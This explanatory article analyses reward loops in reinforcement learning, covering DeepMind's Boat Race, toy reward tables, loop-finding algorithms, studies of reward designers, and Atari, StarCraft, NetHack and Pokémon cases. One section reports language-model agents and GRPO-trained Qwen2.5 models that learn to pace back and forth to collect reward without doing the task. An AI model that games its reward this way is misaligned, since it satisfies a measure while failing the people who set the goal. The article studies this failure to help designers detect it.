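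The two reward sequences match at every step, so no discount factor or time limit can make one worth more than the other. In CoastRunners the loop scored more than the intended behaviour, but in Boat Race it only ties. The intended behaviour is itself a reward loop, which earns 4 per eight-step lap, while each two-step trip back and forth earns 1. Boat Race therefore tests which of two equally rewarded loops the agent ends up in, not whether it prefers looping to finishing.

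An agent can also mix the two strategies in many ways. Whether it goes on or goes back from an arrow tile, it loses 1 point and ends up one step from another 3 points. An agent that tossed a coin on every arrow tile would still earn 50, with an average performance of 50. A total reward of 50 is compatible with every even performance score from 0 to 100, so the reward doesn't indicate how much of the track the agent has covered.

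Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward isn't potential-based. That is true, but a potential that depends only on the agent's cell wouldn't solve it. Without discounting, potential-based rewards sum to zero whenever the agent returns to its starting cell, whether it has completed a lap or just stepped forward and back. The hidden measure gives 8 for a lap and 0 for stepping forward and back. To match that, a potential would also have to depend on how many laps the agent had completed.

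### What the agents learned

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms on the environment. A2C learns from the behaviour of its current policy, while Rainbow, an extension of DQN, can also learn from stored experience that older policies generated. Both used a discount factor of 0.99 and trained for 1 million steps. They ran each algorithm with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs, which left 15 for each.

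Both algorithms learned to collect high reward but scored poorly on the hidden performance measure. In the researchers' words, they "dither instead of completing the boat race". The paper shows the scores only as curves averaged over the 15 runs, so readers can't compare exact figures with the maximums of 50 for reward and 100 for performance, or tell how many runs ended in pure back-and-forth movement.

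Both algorithms probably ended up dithering because it is easier to learn than completing laps, which earns the same reward. Dithering requires the right action in only two cells, compared with eight for a lap. An agent that has just discovered the first arrow tile has already learned that the corner behind it leads to more reward, but may not have learned the same about the corner ahead. It therefore assigns a higher value to going back, even though the two corners are equally good. Once the agent is collecting the maximum reward, learning the rest of the track would not increase it.

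Leike and colleagues judge the agent on a measure it never sees because designers will make mistakes in reward functions in practice and want agents that follow the spirit of an objective. They acknowledge that this can seem unfair, and ask how the agent could know that stepping back and forth isn't an equally valid way to earn reward. They also point out that an agent has a reason to overcome obstacles that reduce its reward, but none to correct a faulty reward function.

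### Later tests with language models

Unlike CoastRunners, Boat Race has had several later tests. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted it to text and gave it to four language models without training them on it. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but no objective or reward rule. Episodes lasted 50 steps, which halves the maximum scores to 25 for reward and 50 for performance. (The paper lists about 50 as the maximum reward, which is the figure for 100 steps.)

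| Model or policy | Reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous clockwise laps | 25 | 50 |
| Back and forth from the start | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track almost perfectly. In an episode that Çağatan and Zhao show in detail, GPT-5-mini got stuck in a two-cell loop after step 36, even though it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. More computation per step raised GPT-5-mini's performance to 21.2, still far below Qwen3-235B-Thinking's.

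Çağatan and Zhao treat these results as evidence of reward hacking without training, but the reward column only weakly supports that. GPT-5-mini earned much less reward than the model that did laps. Çağatan and Zhao also describe Qwen3-235B-Instruct's untold runs as a clear exploit. However, its reward of −19.94 means that it entered an arrow tile correctly only about 10 times in 50 steps, out of a possible 25, which looks more like poor play than an exploit.

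Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward using GRPO, a method that runs several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the behaviour in those that score above the group's average. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both reward and performance. After training, models of every size went back and forth on a single arrow tile. The 7-billion and 14-billion models reached a reward of about 22 out of 25 with a performance near 0, although the researchers ran out of budget before the 14-billion run had fully converged.

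Completing laps beats perfect back-and-forth movement only on the hidden measure. The two earn the same training reward, so GRPO would not favour laps even if a model tried them. Çağatan and Zhao instead blame a lack of exploration, saying the models settle on the nearest reward and never try the "globally optimal" policy of completing laps. More exploration might change which of the tied policies a model finds first, but it can't raise the reward for laps. A bonus for more varied output didn't help at a low setting and produced incoherent text at a high one.

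Changing the reward changes how agents behave. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a search that starts from well-behaved Boat Race agents and looks for nearby policies that exploit the reward. To get the starting agents, the researchers trained ten with PPO, another standard algorithm, on the net-progress score that is normally hidden. They used this score because, they report, an agent trained on the visible reward alone finds the exploit by itself.

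At least one later version of the game may have different rules. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also uses a 5×5 Boat Race, to test whether an agent can discover unstated safety rules through experience. It describes the exploit as using the tiles in the wrong direction. Under DeepMind's rules, an agent that does this earns no bonus and still loses 1 point per step, so results from the 2026 version may not be comparable with the others.

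## Why can the loop not be seen in the reward function?

A reward function gives the reward for each transition, but not which transitions are possible. The transition function determines whether the agent can come back and collect a reward again. Whether coming back is worthwhile also depends on the discount factor and on what ends the episode. The same reward function can therefore lead an agent to loop in one environment and finish the task in another.

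### One reward table, two worlds

In a version of the toy world with the ring and corridor, the finish bonus is 5, γ = 0.99, and the state also records whether the item is in its place. The only positive entries in the reward table are 1 for stepping onto the item's cell while the item is there and 5 for crossing the finish line. The states, actions and reward table are identical whether the item reappears one step after the agent takes it or never reappears.

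If the item reappears, the best policy is to circle forever, which gives a return of 9.46. If it doesn't, the best policy is to do one lap for the item and then take the corridor, which gives a return of 4.60. The table alone is not enough to tell which of these two agents will result.

The discount factor and the termination rule can change the outcome too, with the same reward table:

| Item | γ | What ends the episode | Best policy | Return |
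|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns | 0.99 | the finish | circle for ever | 9.46 |
| never returns | 0.99 | the finish | one lap, then finish | 4.60 |
| returns | 0.95 | the finish | finish at once | 1.79 |
| returns | 0.99 | the finish or a pick-up | finish at once | 4.09 |

At γ = 0.95 the reward loop still exists, but the agent gets a higher return by ignoring it. If a pick-up ends the episode, there is no loop, because the agent can't go round twice.

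*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a case like this in a reward function that a study participant wrote. The test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry.

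A reward function in this environment consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The participant, P23, chose −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. With these rewards, the optimal policy does the task if the food and water are in adjacent corners. If they are in opposite corners, the optimal policy is to stay at the water, hungry but not thirsty, and collect 0.5 per step.

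The longer walk probably explains the difference. On the 4×4 grid, food and water are 3 steps apart in the best case and 9 in the worst. An agent that leaves the water has about a 73% chance of not being thirsty after 3 steps, but only about 39% after 9, so on the long route it usually arrives thirsty and unable to eat.

### A timer missing from the state

Knowing the transition function helps only if the state description is complete. Suppose the item in the ring takes 50 steps to return and γ is 0.999. An agent that circles nonstop finds the item on every fifth lap. Circling is worth about 20.3, compared with 5.8 for one lap followed by the finish.

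Now suppose the designer records the agent's cell and whether the item is there, but not the time since the last pick-up. The agent first picks up the item on step 10, and it returns on step 60. If the recorded runs are 50 steps long, none of them shows the item returning, and the designer will reasonably conclude that the agent can collect it only once. An agent trained on longer runs could still learn to circle, because it receives the reward whether or not the designer has recorded what brings the item back.

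With longer recordings, the designer would see that a lap that starts with the item missing sometimes gives a reward and sometimes doesn't. This would look random, although the timer determines it. A model in which one lap in five gives a reward at random would still get the average reward right and reveal the loop.

An incomplete state description can also make a reward loop appear where none exists. If the item never returns and the designer records only the agent's cell, the one pick-up in the data looks like a reward for entering that cell. Each lap of the ring then seems to give the reward again, although the agent can collect it only once.

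### Searching a small world

If a world is small and its transitions are certain and fully known, a designer can search for reward loops directly. Consider a world with three rooms, A, B and C, and a finish that is the terminal state. The agent starts in A, and the reward table is:

| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| A to B | 2 |
| B to A | −3 |
| B to C | −1 |
| C to A | 0 |
| C to finish | 5 |

Every other entry in the reward table is 0. The designer has set the reward for moving from B back to A at −3, so that the agent can't gain by going back and forth between them. But there is also a door from C to A. If it is open, the agent can go from A to B to C and back to A for a total of 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 per lap, which makes this a reward loop. If the door is locked, trying it leaves the agent in C for no reward, and the only other way to repeat moves before the finish is to go between A and B, which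 loses 1 per lap. The reward table is the same in both cases, but the loop exists only when the door is open.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm can find such a loop automatically. It is a standard method for finding the cheapest routes from a starting point, and it also detects closed routes whose total cost is negative. Reversing the sign of every reward turns rewards into costs, so a reward loop becomes a closed route with a negative cost. The algorithm works out the lowest cost of reaching each state in at most one step, then at most two steps, and so on. With the door open, it gives:

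| Steps allowed | A | B | C | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | – |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −6 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −6 |

A route through four states that never repeats a state has at most three steps. If allowing a fourth step lowers the cost of reaching any state, the new route must contain a loop with a positive total reward. Here the cost of reaching B falls from −2 to −3 on the route A, B, C, A, B. With the door locked, allowing a fourth step changes no cost, so the agent cannot reach a reward loop from A.

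Bellman–Ford shows that a reward loop exists, but not which loop is best. Karp's algorithm finds the highest average reward per step of any closed route. For each state s, it computes Dₖ(s), the largest total reward of a route from the start that reaches s in exactly k steps, for every k up to the number of states, n. It then calculates

(Dₙ(s) − Dₖ(s))/(n − k)

for each k below n for which such a route exists, and keeps the smallest result for each state. The largest of these is the answer.

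In the example, n is 4. The highest total reward for reaching B is 2 in one step, 1 in three steps and 3 in four steps. The formula gives (3 − 2)/3 = 1/3 and (3 − 1)/1 = 2, and the smaller value, 1/3, is the result for B. The results for A and C are negative, and the result for the finish, where the agent stays without earning any reward, is 0. The highest average is therefore 1/3 per step, which is the average of the three-step loop. With the door locked, the highest average is 0.

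Neither algorithm uses the discount factor γ, so neither can determine whether a discounting agent would stay in the loop. To find out, the designer has to solve for the optimal policy. One way is *value iteration*, which starts by giving every state a value of zero. It then repeatedly updates each state's value to the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any action gives. The values converge if γ is below 1. The designer can then follow the best action from state to state and see whether the agent ever reaches the finish.

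With the door open and a discount factor γ of 0.9, finishing is worth 4.64 and looping is worth 3.65, so the agent finishes. At γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 5.85 and looping is worth 33.7, so the agent loops. The better choice changes from finishing to looping at a γ of about 0.929. With the door locked, finishing is best at every γ above zero.

Value iteration also works when transitions involve chance. The cycle searches don't carry over directly, because an agent can't be sure of following a particular cycle when its actions have uncertain outcomes.

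### Which changes to the rewards are harmless?

Designers often adjust a reward function and want to know whether this will change what the agent does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes preserve the optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states and a γ between 0 and 1.

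Their condition starts from a number Ψ(s) for each state s. The new reward function has the same optimal policies as the old one if somebody can choose these numbers so that, for every state and action,

expected value of (new reward + γΨ(next state)) ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ(s) is then the best discounted return available from s under the new rewards, with the first reward counted in full. The expected value depends on the transition function, and γ appears in the formula directly, so a change that is harmless in one setting may not be in another.

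In the four-state world, suppose the designer lowers the C-to-A reward from 0 to −2. With the door locked, this doesn't change the optimal policy. With the door open and γ = 0.9, it doesn't either, because the agent was going to finish anyway. But with the door open and γ = 0.99, it makes an agent that would have looped finish instead. Potential-based shaping is special because it preserves the optimal policies in every world, provided it uses the same γ as the agent.

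The problem is harder when designers develop a reward function in one world, such as a simulator, and use it in another, such as on a real robot. Skalse and colleagues show that two reward functions can give every action the same expected reward in the first world but different expected rewards in the second. If an action's possible outcomes change between the worlds, one of the reward functions can be chosen to give that action any expected reward in the second world.

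While the door is locked, the agent never moves from C to A, so the reward for that move has no effect, whether it is −100 or 100. Once the door is open, a lap is worth 1 plus that reward. However thoroughly the designer tested the agent with the door locked, they couldn't tell whether there would be a loop with it open.

This result is about reward functions learned from data, which may leave the rewards for untried transitions undetermined. It also requires rewards that depend on the state the agent reaches, not just on its current state and action. A loop can appear without either condition, as in the example of the item in the ring. There, the designer knows the whole reward table and doesn't change it, and the loop appears only because the item starts to return.

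### Worlds too large to search

Most worlds are too large for an exhaustive search. If a game has 30 items and each can be present or absent, there are over a billion combinations for every position of the agent. A designer can usually run a simulator but can't list all of its states. A physical robot never returns to exactly the same state, so its repeated movements are only approximately loops, and a search would also need a rule for which states to treat as the same.

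The usual alternative to inspecting the reward function is to train an agent and watch what it does. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on self-driving and found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in their reward functions. They suggest that this is because the designers had mostly worked by trial and error, and would have noticed and removed such a loophole.

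An agent that doesn't loop is weaker evidence, because it may have failed to find the loop. Booth and colleagues show how much can depend on the learning algorithm. With one reward function in Hungry Thirsty, agents trained with DDQN accumulated an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, while agents trained with A2C accumulated 107. If a loop is hard to find, a designer could see no looping with a weaker algorithm and then get a looping agent after switching to a stronger one.

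Designers can also check a reward function without training an agent, by calculating the returns of sample trajectories. Knox and colleagues recommend taking a trajectory that contains undesirable behaviour and changing it just enough to remove that behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. They illustrate this with an agent that goes in circles to collect rewards for progress and never reaches its goal.

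In the toy world with γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 5, it is enough to test one lap, because a lap worth doing once there is worth repeating forever. Adding a lap before the finish raises the return.

It takes a longer sample to show that circling alone can return more than finishing. Finishing returns 4.09, while five laps return 3.74 and six return 4.28. A designer who looked only at 50-step clips would see the reward function rank finishing above circling, as it should, and would miss the loop.

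*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) turns such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, or probability distributions over them, and the coefficient measures how closely this ranking matches the ranking by discounted return. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

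In one example, the person ranks a successful drive first, staying parked second, a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash third and a certain crash last. The gamble has a higher return than staying parked, but ranking the outcomes by return otherwise gives the same order. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The coefficient can detect a reward loop only if some of the trajectories contain it and are long enough. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a sample from one part of the environment may not reveal problems elsewhere, and suggest collecting qualitatively different behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In Hungry Thirsty, a 4×4 grid, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200. That is encouraging, but most environments have far more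 places for a loop to go unnoticed.

### How well do designers read reward functions?

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. All 30 had done research involving reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. The researchers then used value iteration to find an approximately optimal policy for each submitted reward function in each of the 12 placements of food and water. They compared each policy's score with that of a policy optimised for a reward of 1 on every step on which the agent was not hungry.

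Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward function that failed in at least one placement of the food and water. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the reward functions worked, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners, so at least 11 worked in one placement and failed in another. Booth and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were reward loops, but they describe some that were.

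One participant, P25, ranked the four combinations of hunger and thirst from best to worst and assigned numbers to match: 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The optimal policy for these numbers is to drink water indefinitely. Each number is a plausible judgement of how good that situation is, but the agent maximises total reward, and it can collect 0.3 repeatedly without leaving the water.

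According to Booth and colleagues, this habit of rating situations one at a time was the main reason that reward functions failed to express the task. They found it in 83% of participants, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. Noticing the problem didn't always prevent it. Participant P23 said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23 also wrote the reward function that keeps the agent at the water in the harder layout, and it gives 0.5 for exactly that situation.

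Some loops are easy to see in the reward values if the designer knows the world. For a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues discarded every reward function in which the reward for being hungry but not thirsty was at least as high as the rewards for both situations without hunger, since the agent would then just go to the water and drink. But the reward functions from P23 and P25 would have passed this filter, because they give the highest reward, 1, for being neither hungry nor thirsty.

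Published reward functions have similar problems. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. The drive that crashed had the higher return in seven of the nine reviewed papers for which they could calculate both returns. As with a reward loop, the people who chose the individual rewards got the order of the totals wrong, though no loop is involved here.

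Knox and colleagues also found that only one of the ten papers they examined in detail fully specified the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and length of a time step. For the other nine, they had to ask the researchers for the missing details. Without those details, a reader would have lacked information needed to work out whether a loop was worthwhile.

Muslimani and colleagues tested in 2025 whether practitioners could tell which of two reward functions would train better agents. Eleven practitioners compared reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, using an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They were right 65% of the time with only the reward functions and the ranked trajectories, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also had the alignment coefficient, and 95% when they had a chart of the rankings as well. One participant complained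 that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked practitioners to set the rewards themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad, and its reward function has eight adjustable weights. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change, while five saw only the returns of the sample trajectories. Agents trained on the first group's final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs, compared with 20% for the second group.

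The size of that difference is very uncertain because there were so few participants. The second group's average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would produce. Participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so the coefficient didn't save them much work.

Language models now write reward functions too, and the main way to check these functions is still to train agents on them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model proposes a reward function and revises it based on how agents trained on it behave. One of these methods, CARD, first checks that a proposed reward function ranks successful trajectories from earlier rounds above failed ones. This can avoid a wasted training run, but if no earlier agent has found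 a loop, the stored trajectories won't contain it.

A high score on an environment's own reward doesn't rule out a loop either. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the environment's reference reward. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. They also wrote two simple policies by hand, which earned comparable rewards on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

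## Which other games have produced reward loops?

Researchers have reported reward loops in several Atari games, StarCraft II, NetHack and Pokémon Red. The looping agents look much alike on video, but some had probably found the best way to score, while others never learned to move on, which would have scored far more.

### Optimal loop or bad habit?

Researchers can tell the two apart by comparing the return from looping with the return from the best known way of finishing. If finishing gives more, the problem is in the learning, and more exploration or longer training might fix it. If looping gives more, a better learner would loop just as much, so somebody has to change the rewards, the environment or the discount factor.

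In the toy world with a bonus of 5, circling is a mistake at γ = 0.95 but correct at γ = 0.99.

A single finishing route that beats the loop proves that the loop isn't optimal. But a loop that beats every known finishing route might still not be the best policy, since someone could find a better route later, or the agent might do better by looping for a while and finishing just before time runs out.

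The comparison also has to use the reward the agent trained on, which in Atari games is often not the score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the usual practice of clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, so that gains of 10 and 1,000 points both count as 1. In Bowling, the paper's two agents learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock the pins down one by one. Ten strikes in a row would earn a single reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1. Both agents averaged about 30 points.

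Clipping can create a loop in the same way. Suppose an agent can collect a 50-point bonus every 10 steps, or spend 40 steps clearing a level for 1,000 points. In 40 steps, the bonuses add only 200 points to the score. But if clipping caps each reward at 1, the four bonuses are worth 4 and the level is worth 1. The agent would then get more training reward by collecting bonuses, even though its score would be lower.

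### Five loops in Atari games

Toromanoff and colleagues trained two agents, Rainbow and their extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, on 61 Atari games. Each agent trained on each game for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. They report that in some games the agent soon found a loop that gave small rewards continuously and stayed in it for the rest of training.

The paper's main example is Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent took the same bonus over and over until the game timed out. The paper reports very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, but doesn't specify which rewards the agents were repeating in those games. It adds that the Kangaroo agent collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next one.

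The table gives Rainbow-IQN's average score at four points in training, with no limit on the length of a game.

| Game | 10M frames | 50M | 100M | 200M | Human world record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 756 | 1,325 | 1,402 | 1,412 | 82,058 |
| Elevator Action | 2 | 0 | 43,490 | 77,010 | none registered |
| Kangaroo | 1,740 | 4,416 | 7,088 | 9,567 | 1,424,600 |
| Krull | 6,780 | 8,804 | 9,132 | 9,410 | 104,100 |
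| Tutankham | 129 | 178 | 284 | 288 | 5,384 |

Four of the games with loops have a human world record, and Rainbow-IQN scored far below it in each. The record is 58 times the agent's score in Bank Heist and about 149 times its score in Kangaroo. Yet in all four games the agent beat the human baseline that most Atari research uses (753 in Bank Heist), which Toromanoff and colleagues consider a beginner's score. A researcher who checked only whether the agent was "superhuman" by that baseline would have had no reason to look for a loop.

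It's harder to say whether the loops were optimal for the clipped reward. Clipping alone could rank the agent above the record holder in Bank Heist only if the record holder's average reward were more than 58 times the agent's, which seems unlikely. But people set these records over several hours, and an agent that discounts heavily gives almost no weight to points that far away. A slow route to a very high score can therefore have a lower discounted return than a quick, small loop. We would need scoring rates for both styles of play to settle this, and they can't be worked out from total scores alone.

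Toromanoff and colleagues treat the loops as learning failures and call them sub-optimal. They mainly blame poor exploration for the loop in Kangaroo, and suggest that reward clipping may make it worse because a larger reward for changing level would count no more than any other.

The training curves suggest an early habit more strongly in some games than in others. In Bank Heist, the agent had reached 94% of its final score after a quarter of its training. In Kangaroo, its score more than doubled between 50 million and 200 million frames, so it was still improving at whatever it was doing on the first level. In Elevator Action, it scored almost nothing for the first 50 million frames, well below the 4,387 points of random play, so it learned any profitable loop later.

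In Bank Heist, the agents' average scores are identical whether the game stops after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes or not at all. If the agents had kept collecting a bonus until an outside time limit stopped them, they would have scored about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. They must have stopped scoring within the first five minutes, so the "timeout" was perhaps a limit inside the game. The scores in Kangaroo and Krull don't change with the time limit either, and those in Tutankham barely do.

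Elevator Action comes closest to a steady loop. Rainbow scored 13,421 points in 5 minutes and 85,499 in 30, slightly more than six times the score in six times the time. But removing the time limit didn't raise the score further, and Toromanoff and colleagues don't explain why.

These results come from one training run per agent and game, except for Krull, which had five runs per agent. They are enough to establish that the agents played poorly, but not to reconstruct the loops, because they don't include lap lengths or points per lap.

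### Scoring without end

Scoring did continue in three other games. Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN were both still gaining points after 100 hours in Atlantis and Defender, as was Rainbow-IQN in Asteroids. In Atlantis, Rainbow scored about 859,000 points in half an hour. At that rate it would pass the world record of 10.6 million in a little over six hours.

These agents collect recurring rewards indefinitely without leaving a task unfinished. In all three games, the player fends off attackers or asteroids for as long as possible, so the designer wants the agent to keep playing, just as the mail robot is meant to keep delivering mail.

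Asteroids also shows that endless scoring can depend on an agent's skill. Playing the same game for the same rewards, Rainbow-IQN scored endlessly in all five of its training runs, while Rainbow never did and averaged only 1,717 points.

### How long should a game last?

Games that never end make agents hard to compare, and researchers disagree about when to stop them. Machado and colleagues proposed stopping each game after 5 minutes, while most later work allows 30.

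Toromanoff and colleagues argue against any cap on episode length. With a cap, the score of an agent that never dies depends mostly on how long it is allowed to play. Agents good enough to reach the cap get nearly the same score, so their scores can't be used to rank them. A cap also prevents a fair comparison with human records that took hours to set.

They stop a game after five minutes without a reward instead of limiting total playing time. They introduced this rule because of bugs in the emulator, the software that runs the old games. In BattleZone, an agent could sometimes act randomly for more than 20 hours without earning a reward or ending the game. The rule should also stop an agent stuck in a cycle that earns no reward. It can't stop a loop that earns rewards less than five minutes apart, because each reward restarts the clock.

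Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, claims that games like Kangaroo "will never stop being tracked in a circle", but gives no figures. Fan calls the uncapped proposal unreasonable for this reason and argues for a 30-minute cap, partly because a good agent should reach a high score quickly.

The results for Kangaroo don't support it. Rainbow averaged the same 13,242 points with a 5-minute cap, a 30-minute cap and no cap. If it had looped for reward indefinitely, it would have scored far more without a cap, and the five-minute rule would have ended the game if it had looped without reward. Other agents might behave differently, but these two provide no example of the endless game that worries Fan.

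Still, uncapped evaluation has a weakness that supports Fan's side. Toromanoff and colleagues record a score as infinite if it is still rising after 100 hours, and count it as twice the world record when they average over games. Suppose an agent in Kangaroo collected 100 points every four minutes and did nothing else. After 100 hours it would have 150,000 points, about a tenth of the record, but the average would count its score as 200% of the record. Publishing points per hour as well would make such an agent easier to identify.

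Toromanoff and colleagues apply the same limits during training, so endless games also use up training time. At 60 frames a second, a 100-hour game takes 21.6 million frames, more than a tenth of the agent's training. With a 30-minute cap, the agent would return to the start 200 times in those 100 hours, each time with a chance to try something else.

### Shields that grow back, monsters that keep coming

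*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, includes more recent cases. It collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them new and written by the researchers involved. One of these cases is a respawning reward in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army.

To help the agents learn, the designers rewarded them for damage to enemy units' hit points and shields. But the Protoss, one of the game's races, have units whose shields regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that agents passed up chances to eliminate Protoss units and instead repeatedly let their shields recover before attacking again.

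Rewarding damage makes sense when an enemy can't recover. Suppose instead that a unit has 100 hit points and a rechargeable shield of 50 points, and that each point of damage earns a reward of 1. Destroying the unit at once earns 150. Stripping its shield three times, letting it recharge in between, earns the same amount and leaves the unit alive, so the agents can continue. If they destroy it before the battle ends, they earn even more. To make a quick victory more rewarding, its bonus would have to exceed everything the agents could still earn from the shield.

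Samvelyan says the behaviour maximised the reward, but gives no returns for cycling or for winning quickly, and doesn't say whether the agents went on to win. The loop was probably optimal or close to it, given how easily damage adds up, but readers can't check this.

In NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game, the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents achieve this so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone, so researchers usually train them on the game score. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents at a 2021 NetHack competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper.

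The test is hard to apply here because there is no agent that finishes the game to compare them with. An expert's score might show that finishing earns more reward in principle. But if an agent that goes deeper usually dies, camping could still be the best policy available to it. The agents' state also changes as they fight, so this is a loop only in the loose sense that they keep repeating a rewarded activity in one place.

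These anecdotes show that loops still surprise experienced researchers, but not how common loops are. Dharna and colleagues selected their cases because they were surprising, and nobody has counted the training runs in which no loop appeared. Teams also have little reason to write about loops they fix quickly, and they can't report loops they don't notice.

The Atari results come closer to showing how often games produce reward loops, because Toromanoff and colleagues didn't pick their games for having them. They name five games with loops out of 61, or about 8%. This figure is rough because they don't report searching every game for loops and used only two closely related agents.

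### Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red has long stretches with few clear signs of progress, so people who train agents on it add many smaller rewards, and several of those have turned out to be repeatable. In a case that Dharna and colleagues include, Peter Whidden rewarded his agent for seeing new screens. The program stored earlier screens and gave a reward whenever the current one differed enough from all of them.

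This got the agent out of its starting room, but it then stayed in one part of the first town, where changing combinations of animated flowers, moving water and people walking about kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

This wasn't strictly a closed loop. Each new screen went into the collection and couldn't earn a reward again, so the agent never returned to the same state. There were enough slightly different screens to last through training. Whidden says that watching the flowers satisfied the objective better than travelling on. That may be true, but the account includes no returns, and an agent that reached new towns would also have collected rewards for new screens.

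The two other projects involve more deliberate reward design. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) describes earlier work by Pleines and colleagues, whose agent reached the game's second gym with a reward function of more than 25 parts. *PokeRL* reports that some of the bonuses backfired and that badly tuned ones encouraged the agent to grind (fight easy battles repeatedly) or to skip compulsory events. Grinding is a reward loop if each battle earns a reward, but we can't compare its rewards with those for moving on without knowing the size of the bonuses.

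Mudireddy and Patibandla trained their own agents on three early parts of the game: leaving the house, reaching the tall grass outside town and winning the first battle against a rival. In early trials, agents fell into cycles such as pacing between two tiles. According to Mudireddy and Patibandla, this pacing earned small positive rewards for movement, so at least some of the cycles were reward loops.

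The reward table gives 0.2 for each tile the agent moves, even if it has been there before, and 15 for reaching a new map for the first time. An agent one step from the front door could earn the same 15 by pacing for 75 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, pacing forever would be worth 200 without penalties. Unless the step limit was short, the agent had an incentive to stay in the house.

Pacing may have earned the agent even more reward. The table also lists a reward of 1 for "movement to a new tile", separate from the 0.5 for a first visit to a position. If "new" only means different from the tile the agent was just on, each step of pacing earned 1.2.

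To break the loops, Mudireddy and Patibandla added penalties for visiting a tile more than three times, for repeating patterns of actions and for returning to places near recent positions. Individual penalties ranged from 0.02 to 0.2. If all three applied at the highest rate on every step, they would subtract 0.6 per step, which would outweigh a pacing reward of 0.2 per step but not one of 1.2. The system also gives a small bonus for breaking out of a repetitive pattern. An agent could in principle earn this bonus repeatedly by falling back into a pattern, although Mudireddy and Patibandla report no such case.

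In samples of 1,000 episodes each, the share of "loop episodes" fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. An episode counted if the agent visited one position more than ten times or if the detector for repeated actions fired more than 20 times. These figures don't measure reward loops, because episodes counted whether or not the agent earned any reward. Before Mudireddy and Patibandla penalised button-mashing, about 60% of actions were pressing A or doing nothing, so the agent may have just been stuck in some of these episodes.

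The measure also covers much the same behavior that the penalties discourage. Agents that lose reward for revisiting tiles and repeating actions will tend to do less of both, even if they get no better at the game. With the full system, agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60% and won about half of their battles. Mudireddy and Patibandla give no comparable figures for agents without the anti-loop system, so it's unclear how many more agents left the house because of it.

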